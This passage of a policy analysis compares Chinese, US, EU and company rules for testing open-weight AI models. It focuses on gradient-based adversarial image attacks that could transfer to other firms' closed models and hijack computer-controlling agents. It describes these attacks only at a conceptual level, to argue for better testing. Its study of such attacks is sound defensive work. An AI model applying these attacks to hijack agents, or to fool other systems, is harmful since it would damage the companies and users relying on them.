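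In October the government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. The draft was still open for public comment when ChinaTechNews reported on it. It is unclear whether posting a general-purpose model's weights online would count as an export. If it did, the rule could stop some releases, but the reason would be what the model can do to computer networks.

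Broader guidance from TC260, a national standards committee, asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and security duties that come with a downloaded model, and state which uses they prohibit. A warning about altered images would fit this guidance, but a developer would first have to test the model on such images.

China's current tiered control therefore comes mainly from the companies. DeepSeek's tiers and Z.AI's zones both include the option of withholding a model's weights.

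### The United States after the NTIA report

In a 2024 report, NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights yet, because the evidence did not justify restrictions. It recommended that officials collect evidence, watch for specific warning signs and prepare to act if the risks grew. President Biden had requested the report in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish open-weight models.

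Nothing has fully replaced the monitoring that NTIA recommended. CAISI tests some prominent open-weight models, but it assessed GLM-5.2 only after the model's weights were public. Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to test models before publishing their weights.

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Its duties depend on developers' revenue and how much computing they used for training, and apply whether or not they publish the weights.

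The law focuses on catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An adversarial image that hijacked computer-controlling agents at many companies might conceivably cause that much damage, but ordinary invoice fraud would not. The developer largely decides for itself which tests its framework includes.

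### The answers compared

| Policy or law | Tests without safeguards | Gradient attacks on inputs | Harm to other models or products |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy, from press accounts | Yes, with server filters off | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI framework | Yes, including malicious fine-tuning | Implied by full-access audits | Names flaws inherited by products, but sets no test |
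| OpenAI's study of gpt-oss | Yes, including malicious fine-tuning | Absent | Absent |
| Moonshot's stated limit | Not stated | Absent | Covers hacking in general |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Expected under the code of practice | Implied by "adversarial testing" | Implied by the definition of systemic risk |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not specified | Names adversarial examples, but not gradients | Covers the product itself, not the model's release |
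| California's Senate Bill 53 | Left to the developer | Not specified | Only if the harm is catastrophic |

None of the entries mentions the risk that images prepared using one company's open model will fool another company's closed model. Gipiškis and colleagues had listed that risk for standards writers in 2024.

### Reasons for leaving gradient attacks out

Developers more readily explain why they run certain tests than why they omit others. DeepSeek tests without its filters because they stay on its servers when it releases the weights. It also says that openness is not itself the risk and that its policy is meant to preserve the benefits of open release. Concordia AI and Z.AI want to focus on the few releases with the greatest consequences. Neither gives a reason for omitting gradient attacks on inputs.

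The most likely explanation is that these policies grew out of concern about catastrophic misuse, which is easier to achieve by fine-tuning a model than by altering images. The reason to test altered images is that they could harm other people's systems, and most of the policies were not written to address that harm.

A requirement would also be hard to write well. The tests of M-Attack showed that an attack's success rate depends heavily on the cut-off for counting it as a success, so a maximum rate would mean little without a standard way of measuring it. Because developers would be testing their own models, they could comply by running an old or weak attack. To get a meaningful result, regulators would have to specify the strength of the attack or have someone else carry it out.
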